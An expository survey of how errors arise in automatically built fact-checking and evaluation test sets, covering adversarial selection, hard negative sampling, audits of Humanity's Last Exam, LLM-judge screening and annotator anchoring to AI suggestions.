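Many false claims turn out to be too easy, whatever method is used to make them. Test makers therefore often use *adversarial selection*, in which they generate a large pool, run a strong model on it and keep only the claims that the model gets wrong. For claims meant to be false, this means keeping the ones that the model accepts. But a good model also accepts any that are accidentally true. Whether the model was fooled or the claim is true, the test maker sees only a verdict that disagrees with the intended label.

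### How the errors build up

Suppose that a share t of the candidates is accidentally true and the rest are false. The selecting model accepts a true claim with probability b and rejects a false one with probability a. By Bayes' rule, the mislabelled share of the claims it accepts is

tb / (tb + (1 − t)(1 − a)).

If 150 of 1,000 candidate claims are accidentally true, and a model correctly judges 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones (a = b = 0.9), it accepts 135 of the 150 true claims and 85 of the 850 false ones. The test maker keeps these 220 claims. Of these, 61% have the wrong gold label, so a perfect verifier would score 39% on this set.

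A starting share of 15% is plausible. Liu and colleagues' reviewer rejected about 15% of the claims made from reasoning graphs, although more of the rejected claims were ambiguous than true.

A better selecting model makes the problem worse, because it accepts fewer of the valid negatives and more of the true claims:

| Accuracy of the selecting model | Valid negatives kept | Accidentally true claims kept | Mislabelled share |
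|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 425 | 75 | 15% |
| 70% | 255 | 105 | 29% |
| 80% | 170 | 120 | 41% |
| 90% | 85 | 135 | 61% |
| 98% | 17 | 147 | 90% |

When the model's accuracy reaches 85%, its error rate equals the generator's, and half of the kept claims are mislabelled. CoverBench's selection was fairly safe because its models worked without the evidence and were probably close to guessing, as in the first row.

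Before selection, the odds that a claim is mislabelled are 150 to 850, and selection multiplies them by b/(1 − a), which is 9 here. To end up with no more than 5% wrong labels, the test maker would need to start with a pool in which at most 0.6% of the claims were accidentally true. Selection also concentrates ambiguous claims, though less than true ones. If the model accepts half of them, they survive at five times the rate of valid negatives.

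Some test makers keep a claim only if several models fail on it, which raises the factor again. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would both accept about 9 of the valid negatives and 122 of the true claims, so 93% of the set would be mislabelled. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the actual figure would be lower.

People can check the claims after selection, but a much larger share of the labels is then wrong. A reviewer who correctly judges 90% of the mislabelled claims and 90% of the correctly labelled ones would reduce the mislabelled share from 61% to 15%, the same as before selection. On the unselected pool, the same reviewer would have reduced it from 15% to 2%. Reviewing before selection does not help if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the model's, because about the same claims survive in either order. It can also be misleading, since an audit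 of the reviewed pool would find 2% wrong labels while the finished test had 15%.

### Harder sampling finds more true triples

*HaSa* (Zhang, Zhang and Molybog, 2023) tested the effect directly on knowledge graphs. It hid 30% of the triples in two standard graphs, so that these facts were true but missing. For each remaining triple, it made negatives by replacing the tail and counted how many matched a hidden fact.

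They drew the new tails in two ways. The simple method chose tails according to how often they appeared in the data. The hard method weighted each tail in proportion to exp(q · v), where q is a vector for the head and relation together and v is a vector for the tail, so it more often drew tails that the model scored as plausible. In their example, "New York adjoins New Caledonia" is a harder negative than "New York adjoins *Avatar*", the film.

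The hard method produced "far more" accidentally true triples on both graphs. This is good evidence because the two methods used the same data and differed only in how they drew the tails. The absolute counts are too low, since they miss true triples absent from the original graph. CoDEx, which took its candidates from models' top predictions, needed hand labelling for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues also found that accidentally true tails tended to be closer to the head in the graph, so in training they estimated how much the nearby true triples contributed to the negatives and subtracted that contribution. FactKG's distance rule relies on the same pattern.

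### Attacks that also fooled people

Automatic attacks go further than selection by searching for changes that make a model fail. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) ran such attacks on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. The attacks swapped words for near-synonyms, added typos or rearranged sentences. An attack is invalid if it changes the correct answer or makes it unclear.

The paper's summary puts the share of invalid or ambiguous attacks at around 90%, but people rejected fewer than that because a program had already discarded most of the attacks. It removed those that failed to fool all three of the models used for selection or that changed too much of the text. Five annotators then judged each remaining item, which passed only if at least four of them chose the original label. The table gives percentages for the attacks that changed individual words. Its last column,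 calculated from the published rates, shows the percentage of judged items that the annotators rejected.

| Task | Discarded automatically | Rejected by people | Kept | Rejected, of those people saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 77.6 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 53 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 80.8 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 71 |
| The same, with other texts (RTE) | 77.4 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 58 |
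| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 82.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 70 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 84.7 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 68 |

Some of these rejections come from the strict rule. On ordinary GLUE items, individual annotators were right 80% to 89% of the time, depending on the task. If their mistakes were independent, between 9% and 25% of ordinary items would fail to get four correct votes out of five. That is still far below the 53% to 71% rejected here, so the attacks probably damaged many of the items. The figures do not separate damage from the edits from the effect of selection, because nobody judged the attacks that had failed to fool the models.

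A few bad items apparently remained in the test set. In one published example, the task was to compare a question about whether a person can learn mixed martial arts at 26 with one about learning it at 24, and the gold label was "not equivalent". The attack changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?", which means the same as the second, but the label stayed the same. All three selecting models answered "equivalent", and their answers were counted as a successful attack.

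FEVER 2.0, a 2019 competition based on the FEVER test set, took account of such cases in its scoring. Some teams wrote claims intended to defeat other teams' fact-checking systems. The organisers scored each attack a by its *potency*:

potency(a) = cₐ × (1/|S|) × Σ (1 − f(s, a)), summed over the systems s in S.

Here f(s, a) is the score of system s on the attack's claims, from 0 to 1, and cₐ is the share of those claims that are correct, meaning grammatical, properly labelled and within the guidelines. If every system scores 0 on an attack's claims but only 39% of the claims are correct, as in the worked example's set of 220, the attack gets 0.39 instead of 1.

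The weighting discourages careless attacks, but it does not fully correct for wrong labels. If the mislabelled claims still count towards f, a perfect verifier is marked wrong on all of them and scores cₐ. The potency against that verifier is then cₐ(1 − cₐ), or 0.24 in the example. Removing the mislabelled claims before scoring would bring this potency to zero.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

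The best-known recent case is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test made of expert questions rather than claims. It has 2,500 very difficult questions with short or multiple-choice answers. Contributors had to put each question to several leading models, and only questions that the models failed went on to expert review. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed.

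A question with a wrong official answer would nearly always pass this stage, since a model has little chance of giving the same wrong answer. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and all of these passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%, before expert review. Phan and colleagues noticed that models could still answer some of the final questions, but chose not to filter more strongly. By the same arithmetic, stronger filtering would have raised the share of wrong answers.

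The expert reviewers also spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation, examined the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 using experts and its own AI tools, and found about 29% of the official answers incorrect or misleading when judged against published research. Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, so part of the gap between the two audits comes from the standard for flagging an answer.

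Physics has similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had an official answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer assumed ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong.

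*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used experts and models to review all 2,500 questions. It approved 668 as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up about three quarters of the set, but not all of them had wrong answers. Many revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not count towards the score, and a question could be left as uncertain because the reviewers lacked the expertise to settle it.

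Their results allow a better estimate. They tested models on the questions without images, before and after the revision, and gave separate scores for those where they had changed the problem or the answer. Scores are percentages:

| Model | All questions: before / after | Changed questions: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 / 48 | 19 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 / 47 | 20 / 50 |
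| GPT-5.2 | 33 / 43 | 14 / 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25 / 36 | 8 / 47 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 / 29 | 8 / 43 |

If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed questions' share of the test equals the overall gain divided by the gain on the changed questions. This is about 26% for most of the models. Some changes only repaired notation, so the share of questions with wrong answers is probably lower.

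Once corrected, the changed questions were also easier than the test as a whole, both for these five models and for the two others with published scores. This would be expected if many of these questions had passed the original selection because their answers were wrong, not because they were hard. One computer science question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes words and a large one accepts or rejects them. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The official answer was "less than 1", because of tiny differences between hardware calculations, but in theory the rate is exactly 1. A model that understood the method would have been marked wrong, which would have made the question more likely to be selected.

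Zhai and colleagues used models to suggest corrections, so the scores may also be high because the experts leaned towards answers that models tend to give. The uncertain questions also remain in the full test and probably lower its scores. None of the audits examined questions that the models had initially answered correctly, so they cannot show how much of the error rate comes from selection and how much from rushed reviewing.

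### Selecting with open models, then checking

FACTS Parametric, released in December 2025, uses adversarial selection with more safeguards. It tests whether models can answer factual questions from memory, such as who played the harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe how they built it:

1. Collect questions that reflect what many users ask, favouring less common topics.
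2. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro answer them with a search tool, and keep those where a Wikipedia page in the search results supports the answer.
3. Put the questions to five open-weight models without search, and keep only those that none of the five answered correctly.
4. Have three people check each question and answer.

In the third step, "correctly" means in agreement with Gemini's provisional answer, so a question whose provisional answer is wrong would usually be kept. Suppose that 2% of the provisional answers were wrong and that, for 80% of the other questions, at least one of the five models answered correctly. About 9% of the remaining questions would then have wrong answers. Requiring support from Wikipedia before selection therefore helps, because it lowers the error rate that selection multiplies.

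The human annotators had to search the web beyond the page supplied, and to mark an answer inaccurate if sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if the matter was disputed. If they could not find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer, the question was dropped. Another person had to approve any correction an annotator proposed. After these checks, 2,104 questions remained. The description does not include how many the annotators rejected, which would have shown how far selection had concentrated the errors.

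FACTS Search, a related test in the same collection, puts the steps in a different order. Three people first had to agree that each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change. The final step removed the questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Most wrong answers that the people had missed would remain after that step, so their share would rise after the last human check. The increase is probably small, because a model without search fails most such questions. If it could answer 30% of them, the odds that a remaining question had a wrong answer would rise by a factor of about 1.4.

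### Keeping only what the model gets right

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) select in the opposite direction. They study how parts of a language model respond when another part is disabled, using pairs of true and false statements that differ in a single attribute. They keep only the pairs that the intact model judges correctly. This suits their purpose, since studying how damage affects a correct judgment requires the model to have made one.

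Keeping only the negatives that the model rejects would be a poor way to build a test set. In the worked example, this leaves 765 valid negatives and 15 accidentally true claims. Only 2% of the labels are wrong, but all 85 valid negatives that were hard for the model are gone. The procedure also discards 135 accidentally true claims without anyone noticing them, so the generator looks much more reliable than it was. The 15 that remain are the hardest to find, because the model also labels them false.

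### Does the set only measure the selecting model?

Even if every label were correct, adversarial selection would also distort comparisons between models. A model scores zero on a set made of its own mistakes, while an equally good model with different weaknesses may do well. In the worked example, after all the accidentally true claims have been removed, a second model with 90% accuracy and independent errors would score 90% on the remaining 85 claims. Gardner and colleagues edited contrast sets without using models for this reason. Wang and colleagues summarise a similar concern, raised by Bowman and Dahl in 2021, that a model could top the rankings just by making different errors from the models used for selection.

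Wang and colleagues reply that careful selection solves this. They kept only attacks that fooled all three of the models they used for selection, one based on BERT, one on RoBERTa, and one a RoBERTa ensemble. They point out that ELECTRA, which played no part in the selection, scored even lower than RoBERTa on the resulting test set (41.7 against 50.2), although it scored higher on ordinary GLUE. The attacks therefore exposed some weaknesses that other models share.

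However, T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa, which also played no part in the selection, all did better than RoBERTa on the attacks. T5 is the most informative comparison, because it was slightly worse than RoBERTa on ordinary GLUE (90.4 against 91.4) but clearly better on the attacks (56.8 against 50.2). This suggests that the selection put RoBERTa at a disadvantage, though differences in training could also explain the gap.

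Cheng and colleagues selected questions with open-weight models and ranked proprietary ones, so the proprietary models were not tested on their own mistakes. The selection still wasn't neutral, because Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the provisional answers and was also ranked. It came second with 63.2%, behind Gemini 3 Pro with 76.4%. It had a search tool when it wrote the answers but not when it took the test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 30.6%, so there is no sign of a general advantage for Gemini models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had an advantage that no other model on the leaderboard had. A question could enter the test only if Gemini 2.5 Pro had found an answer that Wikipedia supported, so questions it got wrong even with search were less likely to be included.

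## Automatic screening before people review the claims

Selecting hard claims raises the share with wrong labels, so someone has to check them. Because few projects can pay people to read tens of thousands of claims, test makers usually first run an automatic screen to remove those that look ambiguous, accidentally true or otherwise defective. People then review the remaining claims or, more often, a sample of them.

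A screen can keep a bad claim or remove a good one. Two measures describe how well it avoids these mistakes, and both treat finding a bad claim as the success:

- *Recall* is the share of all bad claims that the screen removes.
- *Precision* is the share of the removed claims that really were bad.

Most builders favour recall, accepting the loss of some good claims in order to remove more bad ones. A language model can easily replace a good claim, but a bad claim left in the finished test makes every careful verifier lose a point. Cho and Lee (2026) state this principle in *RARE* and publish counts that show how many good items are lost by following it. RARE generates questions that require up to four facts from financial, legal or patent documents. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, screened the facts first and then the questions. It removed any question that broke one of five rules, which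 covered faults such as being ambiguous or giving away the answer. Eight researchers then applied the same rules to 240 items from each stage.

| Stage | Bad, removed | Good, removed | Bad, kept | Good, kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 69 | 51 | 8 | 112 | 57.5% | 89.6% |
| Questions | 61 | 59 | 12 | 108 | 50.8% | 83.6% |

The screen found most of the bad items, but 40% to 50% of the items it removed were fine. Cho and Lee report that it missed bad items at a rate of 4.2% (20 of 480), but half of those 480 were items the screen had removed. Of the questions it kept, 10% (12 of 120) were bad.

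The recall figures also depend on this even split between removed and kept questions. If the screen removed only 20% of the questions in normal use, and the share of bad questions in each group stayed the same, its recall would be about 56%.

Low precision can partly reflect the labels used to measure it. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes 25 cases in which an LLM judge flagged an answer that the reference label cleared. Each label covered only one planted error, while the judge could flag any error. On review, 22 of the answers contained a different error, two of the labels were wrong, and one case was unclear. In RARE, the researchers and the judge used the same rules, so this kind of mismatch probably explains less of that judge's low precision.

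### Entailment classifiers

The inference models in NegFilter and FactKG's screen are entailment classifiers. Test makers usually keep an edited claim only if the classifier predicts that it contradicts the original true claim.

*CSMAD* (Gupta, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a classifier helps. Its system checks a claim by having models debate it against its opposite. A language model writes two opposites, one in free form and one as a plain negation. The system uses the free-form version if the classifier predicts that it contradicts the claim, and the negation otherwise.

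In a manual check of 300 claims, 78.0% of the free-form opposites were correct, but only 63.2% of those for precise numerical claims were. After the classifier and the fallback, 95.6% were correct. Bad free-form opposites that passed the classifier therefore make up at most 4.4% of the claims, so the classifier rejected at least 80% of the bad ones. Most of the opposites it rejected either didn't contradict the original claim or were about a different entity or property.

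The fallback is a drawback for a test set because between 19% and 28% of the claims, depending on the dataset, ended up as plain negations, and the word "not" can reveal the label.

A classifier can also err by calling two compatible sentences contradictory. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, notes that sentence pairs written from image captions are typically based on the assumption that the caption describes the whole scene. A classifier trained on such pairs may learn to treat anything unstated as false, and so accept an unsupported claim as a false one. In this set-up, the classifier also doesn't see the evidence, so it cannot detect that the original claim was wrong.

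### Database look-ups

A look-up checks whether a database lists the names in a claim or the relation between them. It avoids a language model's misreadings, but errors or gaps in the database can make its results wrong.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) takes its statements from an existing collection. The collection's makers shuffled the entries of GeoNames, a database of places, and DrugBank, a database of medicines, to produce false statements such as "The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic".

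For drugs with a longer description of their uses, only the first sentence was kept. Shuffling could therefore produce a supposedly false claim that is true, by pairing a drug with a condition mentioned later in its description. City names can cause a similar problem, since a list with one country per name might place Valencia only in Spain, although Venezuela has a Valencia too.

The collection also contains statements about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. Its makers checked invented place names against GeoNames and invented drug and disease names against biomedical databases, then searched the web for both. Dies and colleagues say these checks make a match with something real less likely, but nobody can guarantee that a name never appeared in a model's training data.

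### LLM judges and panels

An LLM judge can receive everything a human reviewer would, including the claim, its intended label, the evidence and a list of questions to answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three judges performed better when they had the source. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.19 to 0.22 without it and 0.34 to 0.48 with it.

*CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three small models, from Microsoft, xAI and Mistral, to screen more than 60,000 claims about large databases. GPT-5 had written the claims from questions with known answers, such as which five Californian cities have the lowest school enrolment. Each model on the panel was given the question, the answer, the claim and its label, and checked whether the label was correct and whether the claim made sense on its own. For claims labelled "not enough information",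 the models also checked whether the wording revealed the database's structure and whether the claim was in the right category.

One judge's objection was enough to remove a claim, and the judges were prompted to answer "no" if unsure. The panel removed about 14% of the claims. It objected to the label in 5.6% of cases and to revealing wording in 11% of the "not enough information" claims.

To test the panel, Theologitis and colleagues labelled 300 claims by hand and used half of them to adjust the prompt. The other 150 contained only four bad claims, and the panel removed all four. The paper reports this as 100% recall, but a panel that catches half of all bad claims would catch all four about 6% of the time. None of the 150 claims had a wrong true-or-false label, so the test can't show whether the panel detects accidentally true claims.

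The sample suggests that the screen's precision was low. If four bad claims in 150 is typical, 2.7% of the claims were bad. The screen removed 14% of the claims, so its precision was at most 19%. Even if the share of bad claims were twice as high, most of the removed claims would have been fine.

Requiring every judge to approve a claim can discard many good claims. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) had two judges check about 104,000 generated claims, which were meant to be true, against official statistics. At least one judge did not approve 16% of the claims, but both withheld approval from only 4.6%, so about 70% of the removals depended on one judge. Many objections concerned how the data was presented, or rounding that the researchers had allowed.

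Native speakers then read a sample of the claims that both judges had approved and marked 13% of the English ones as bad. The two results are not directly comparable, because the judges checked only the facts while the speakers rated the claims more generally. But the screen evidently removed sound claims and still left many that people objected to.

Rules later created the false claims in this dataset by changing numbers, ranks, directions or periods in the approved true claims. Devasier and colleagues describe no second screening for the false claims, although some of these changes can leave a claim true. For example, if a figure rose throughout a ten-year period, it also rose over the last eight years of that period.

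A strict cut-off doesn't guarantee high recall either. In *DKL* (2026), a Llama 3.1 judge rated question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept only those rated 10. This removed 31% of the pairs in two test sets, but only about 71% of those people had identified as ill-formed.

### Thresholds tuned by human spot checks

A screen can also use a model's uncertainty, with a limit set by a person. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for false statements about images. For each object, attribute or relation in an image, a language model that could not see the image proposed four false alternatives. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which can process images, then had to pick the true phrase out of the five.

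If the model gives the five options probabilities p₁ to p₅, its uncertainty is the entropy

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₅ ln p₅).

The entropy H of the model's probabilities over the five options is 0 when one option has all the probability and about 1.61 when all five are equally likely. If the model picked a supposed negative and H was below a threshold, the generator replaced that negative. For example, in one image the true object was "wall" and a proposed negative was "ground". The ground was clearly visible, and the model chose "ground" with an entropy of 0.01, so the generator replaced it with "ceiling".

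To set the threshold, a person inspected ten of the model's wrong picks at the lowest entropy, then ten at a slightly higher level, and so on, stopping when a batch contained no negative that was really in the image. The thresholds were 0.4 or 0.8, depending on the dataset and the type of phrase. A threshold of 0.8 is quite loose, because an even split between two options has an entropy of only 0.69.

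The screen removes some valid negatives and keeps some bad ones. In a picture of two cars, the model wrongly but confidently chose "is behind the", so the generator replaced a valid negative. Xiao and colleagues accept such losses because their main aim is to remove negatives that are true of the image. But the screen misses some of those too, because it acts only when the model picks a negative. If a wall and the ground are both visible and the model picks the intended answer, "wall", the negative "ground" stays even though it is also true.

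### What a clean audit can prove

As with CoverBench's ten-item checks, finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence. If a share p of the items is bad and someone checks n of them at random, the chance of finding no bad items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the audit cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Items checked, no errors found | Error rate could still be |
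|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For FINER's last batch of ten, the limit is about 26%. It applies only to the model's wrong picks near the threshold, which are the ones the benchmark keeps as hard negatives. The model correctly passed over most of the negatives.

The stopping rule weakens the evidence further, because the person kept inspecting batches until one was clean. If 20% of the items were bad, a batch of ten would be clean 11% of the time, but at least one of five such batches would be clean 43% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also had a person inspect small samples after each round of replacements, which should have caught some of the remaining errors.

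*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula. The researchers generated groups of forecasting questions meant to have a fixed logical relationship, such as an event and its opposite, and used an LLM judge to remove groups that lacked it. They then checked 50 approved groups of each of three types and found no errors, which gives an upper limit of 5.8% on the error rate for each type. Pooling all 150 groups gives an overall limit of 2.0%, if the three types are equally common.

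They call this a bound on the judge's false negative rate, which normally means the share of bad items that the judge missed. But they checked only approved groups, so the figure limits the share of bad groups among those kept and shows little about recall, the share of all bad groups that the judge removed. For one type, the judge removed 35 of 404 groups. If 5.8% of the other 369 were bad, about 21 bad groups would remain, and recall would be at most 62%. For another type, the judge removed only one of 1,581 groups, so an audit that found no bad groups is compatible with almost any recall. To estimate recall, a reviewer has to sample claims before the screen, as in ClaimDB, or sample both kept and removed claims, as in RARE.

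### High agreement without one bad item found

Researchers often validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. When nearly all the items are good, agreement can be high even if the judge cannot find the bad ones.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna screened 126,756 of these questions for grammar, ambiguity and whether the negation applied to the whole question, and removed 17%. Three of the researchers then judged 240 questions.

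The judge agreed with the human majority about ambiguity on 217 of the 240 questions (90.4%), but in all 217 cases both had found the question unambiguous.

All three people passed 237 of the questions, so the majority failed at most three. The judge must therefore have failed at least 20 questions that the majority considered clear, and its precision on ambiguity in this sample was zero. A judge that passed every question would have agreed with the majority on at least 98.8% of them.

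*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (o − e)/(1 − e), where o is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Yoon and colleagues report 0.334 for the three criteria together and attribute the low value partly to there being few bad items. For ambiguity alone, their counts give a kappa of zero or slightly below.

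The judge flagged some questions as ambiguous that people considered clear. People found hardly any ambiguous questions, so the sample cannot show how many the judge would miss. The judge did better at checking whether the negation applied to the whole question, where it and the human majority agreed that 18 questions failed.

### Judges that share the verifier's blind spots

Low precision does little harm if a screen removes good claims at random. It matters more if the screen removes the hardest ones, which can happen when the judge and the verifier make the same mistakes. If both models classify a valid hard negative as true, the judge removes it as mislabelled. If both classify an accidentally true claim as false, the judge keeps it and the verifier's rejection counts as correct. Both errors raise the verifier's score.

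Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 100 of 1,000 valid negatives, and a judge wrongly removes 100. If their mistakes are independent, the judge removes only about 10 of the claims that the verifier accepts, and the verifier's score stays at 90%. If their mistakes are identical, the judge removes all 100 and the verifier scores 100%. Adversarial selection makes the problem worse because it keeps only negatives that the selecting model classifies as true. A judge identical to that model would reject the entire set.

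The same model often has several roles. GPT-5.6 Luna screened the negation questions, took the test and graded every model's answers. It gave a new answer to the negated question in 48.0% of cases, compared with 60.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, so it had no obvious advantage. But nobody knows how either model would have done on the removed questions.

In FINER, Qwen2.5-VL-72B picked the true phrase 83% to 94% of the time, depending on the dataset and type of phrase. Xiao and colleagues present this as evidence that the negatives are good. But the generator had already replaced many of the negatives that this model got wrong, so the high accuracy is partly a result of the screening.

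Using the same model to write and judge claims is less of a problem when other models also judge them and any judge can reject a claim. Román Jaimes used GPT-5-mini to write edited sentences, then kept only those that both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved. GPT-5-mini's approval could not override a rejection by Gemini, but its judgments may have added little to Gemini's check.

Using a different model family helps somewhat. Theologitis and colleagues kept OpenAI models off their panel because GPT-5 had written the claims. *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions about Canadian law, uses a judge model from a third family, which must work through the statute before it reads the proposed conclusion. But the judge covered only a sample, and the dataset keeps the unjudged items.

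Models from different companies can still share mistakes, so giving the judge information that the verifier lacks probably helps more. ClaimDB's judges saw the answer to the underlying question, while a verifier has to work it out from a database with 4.6 million records on average. A claim can therefore be easy to screen even when it is hard to verify, although the judges would miss any error in the answer itself.

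Judges have the most influence over items that every model fails. *DatBench* (2026), a collection of tests for models that process images, uses a judge only on those items. In one of its chart datasets, ChartQAPro, the judge removed 335 of 693 such items as ambiguous, mislabelled or too low in resolution. A high share of bad items is to be expected in this group, but the counts don't show how many of the 335 were valid but too hard for the judge.

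Test makers can avoid this risk by flagging items for people to review instead of deleting them. The pipeline behind ClearFacts, a cleaned collection of claims from older test sets, uses LLM judges to flag items. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), an automatic filter flagged 431 of 2,092 items because their planted errors were too obvious. One of the researchers read all 431, confirmed the errors were real, and kept the items with a mark in the published data. Leaving them out changed no reported score by more than 2.4 points.

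## How people validate the claims

The result of a human review depends heavily on what question annotators answer, what they see besides the claim and the evidence, how many of them judge each claim, and how the project combines their verdicts.

### The question and the possible answers

In the simplest protocol, annotators answer yes or no to whether the evidence shows a claim to be false. This forces a verdict on ambiguous claims. If half of all careful readers would call a claim false, a single annotator will accept it as false half the time, and the finished test set will not show that the claim was ambiguous.

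Several recent projects let annotators decline to give a verdict. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators could choose "cannot tell from evidence" when the evidence was too vague, covered only part of the claim or conflicted with itself. That option is too broad for validating negatives because it groups unsupported claims with ambiguous ones. An unsupported claim is a sound negative under the closed-world assumption, but an ambiguous claim is a poor test item under both the closed-world and open-world assumptions. *Jev-ToM* (2026), which tests how well models reason about characters in stories, has separate labels for "not established" and "uncertain".

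An "unclear" label also helps little if the rule for combining verdicts ignores it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators labelled each claim, and the final label was "unclear" only if all three chose it. If each annotator independently called an ambiguous claim unclear 60% of the time, all three would agree in only 22% of cases. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" also overrode "not enough information", because it came with a passage as evidence. This makes sense if one annotator found something the others had missed, but it also lets one careless annotator overrule two careful ones.

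These rules settled 98% of the factuality labels without discussion, and two more annotators discussed the rest. As a check, two people relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But both people worked from the passage used for the original judgment, so they could not have found contrary evidence elsewhere.

Written guidelines can settle some doubtful cases in advance. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a test set of claims in four European languages, gave annotators a rule for approximate figures. A population figure within 10% of the true value counts as correct if the text has "around" or a similar word, and as incorrect if it doesn't. Another project could reasonably choose a different rule, so a verifier needs to be given the rule too.

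### Showing annotators the planted error

Test makers usually know how they made a claim false, so they can show annotators the edit and the intended label. Annotators then don't have to search through a long document, and the explanation keeps them from rejecting a properly false claim because they missed a subtle error. But it may also cause *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The single reviewer of the claims made from reasoning graphs was shown the planted error in each claim, and approved the doubtful claim about TVmax.

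*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured anchoring in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, annotators assigned themes such as "mistrust or skepticism" to 200 quotations from discussions about Covid vaccination. Five people read each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without help, the crowd's themes overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When other annotators saw GPT-4's themes as suggestions, the overlap rose to 81–87%, whether or not they were told the suggestions came from AI.

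The change also raised GPT-4's F1 score from 0.47 against the unaided labels to 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same.

Some of this shift may have been an improvement. With 20 themes to consider, people can easily overlook one that applies, and a suggestion can help them notice it. The task was also subjective, so I expect a smaller effect when annotators judge one claim against a fixed text.

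*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) covers a task closer to claim verification, in which people judged on a three-level scale whether cited documents supported a generated answer. Their labels matched GPT-4o's in 56% of cases when they started from scratch, and in 72% when they edited GPT-4o's labels. The edited labels weren't necessarily worse, since GPT-4o may have been right in some of the cases where unaided people disagreed with it. An independent human judge who reviewed disagreements agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the original human judge.

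*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people accept wrong suggestions by having 2,784 people review greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew which figures were wrong. People caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the definitions, even though the definitions were on every screen.

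Each of these percentages rests on very few items, because there were only ten tables. Everyone also saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't separate anchoring from the difficulty of the task. The pattern is still worrying for validating claims, because the words and numbers in an accidentally true claim often look wrong in just the way the test maker intended, and only someone who works out what the claim means will notice that it is true.

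Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to supply a correction for each figure they rejected. These participants rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones. Requiring extra work for one verdict can therefore make people choose it less often. Jev-ToM's annotators had to write a note for every judgment other than "supported" or "yes", which may have had a similar effect. Asking for a short reason with every verdict would avoid this.

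A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. Among participants who had completed an earlier survey, those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more of the wrong figures.

Showing annotators a model's suggestions doesn't always save time. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), suggestions cut the average time for labelling a video from 190 to 146 seconds. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, unaided annotators took 54 seconds per quotation, while those shown GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions.

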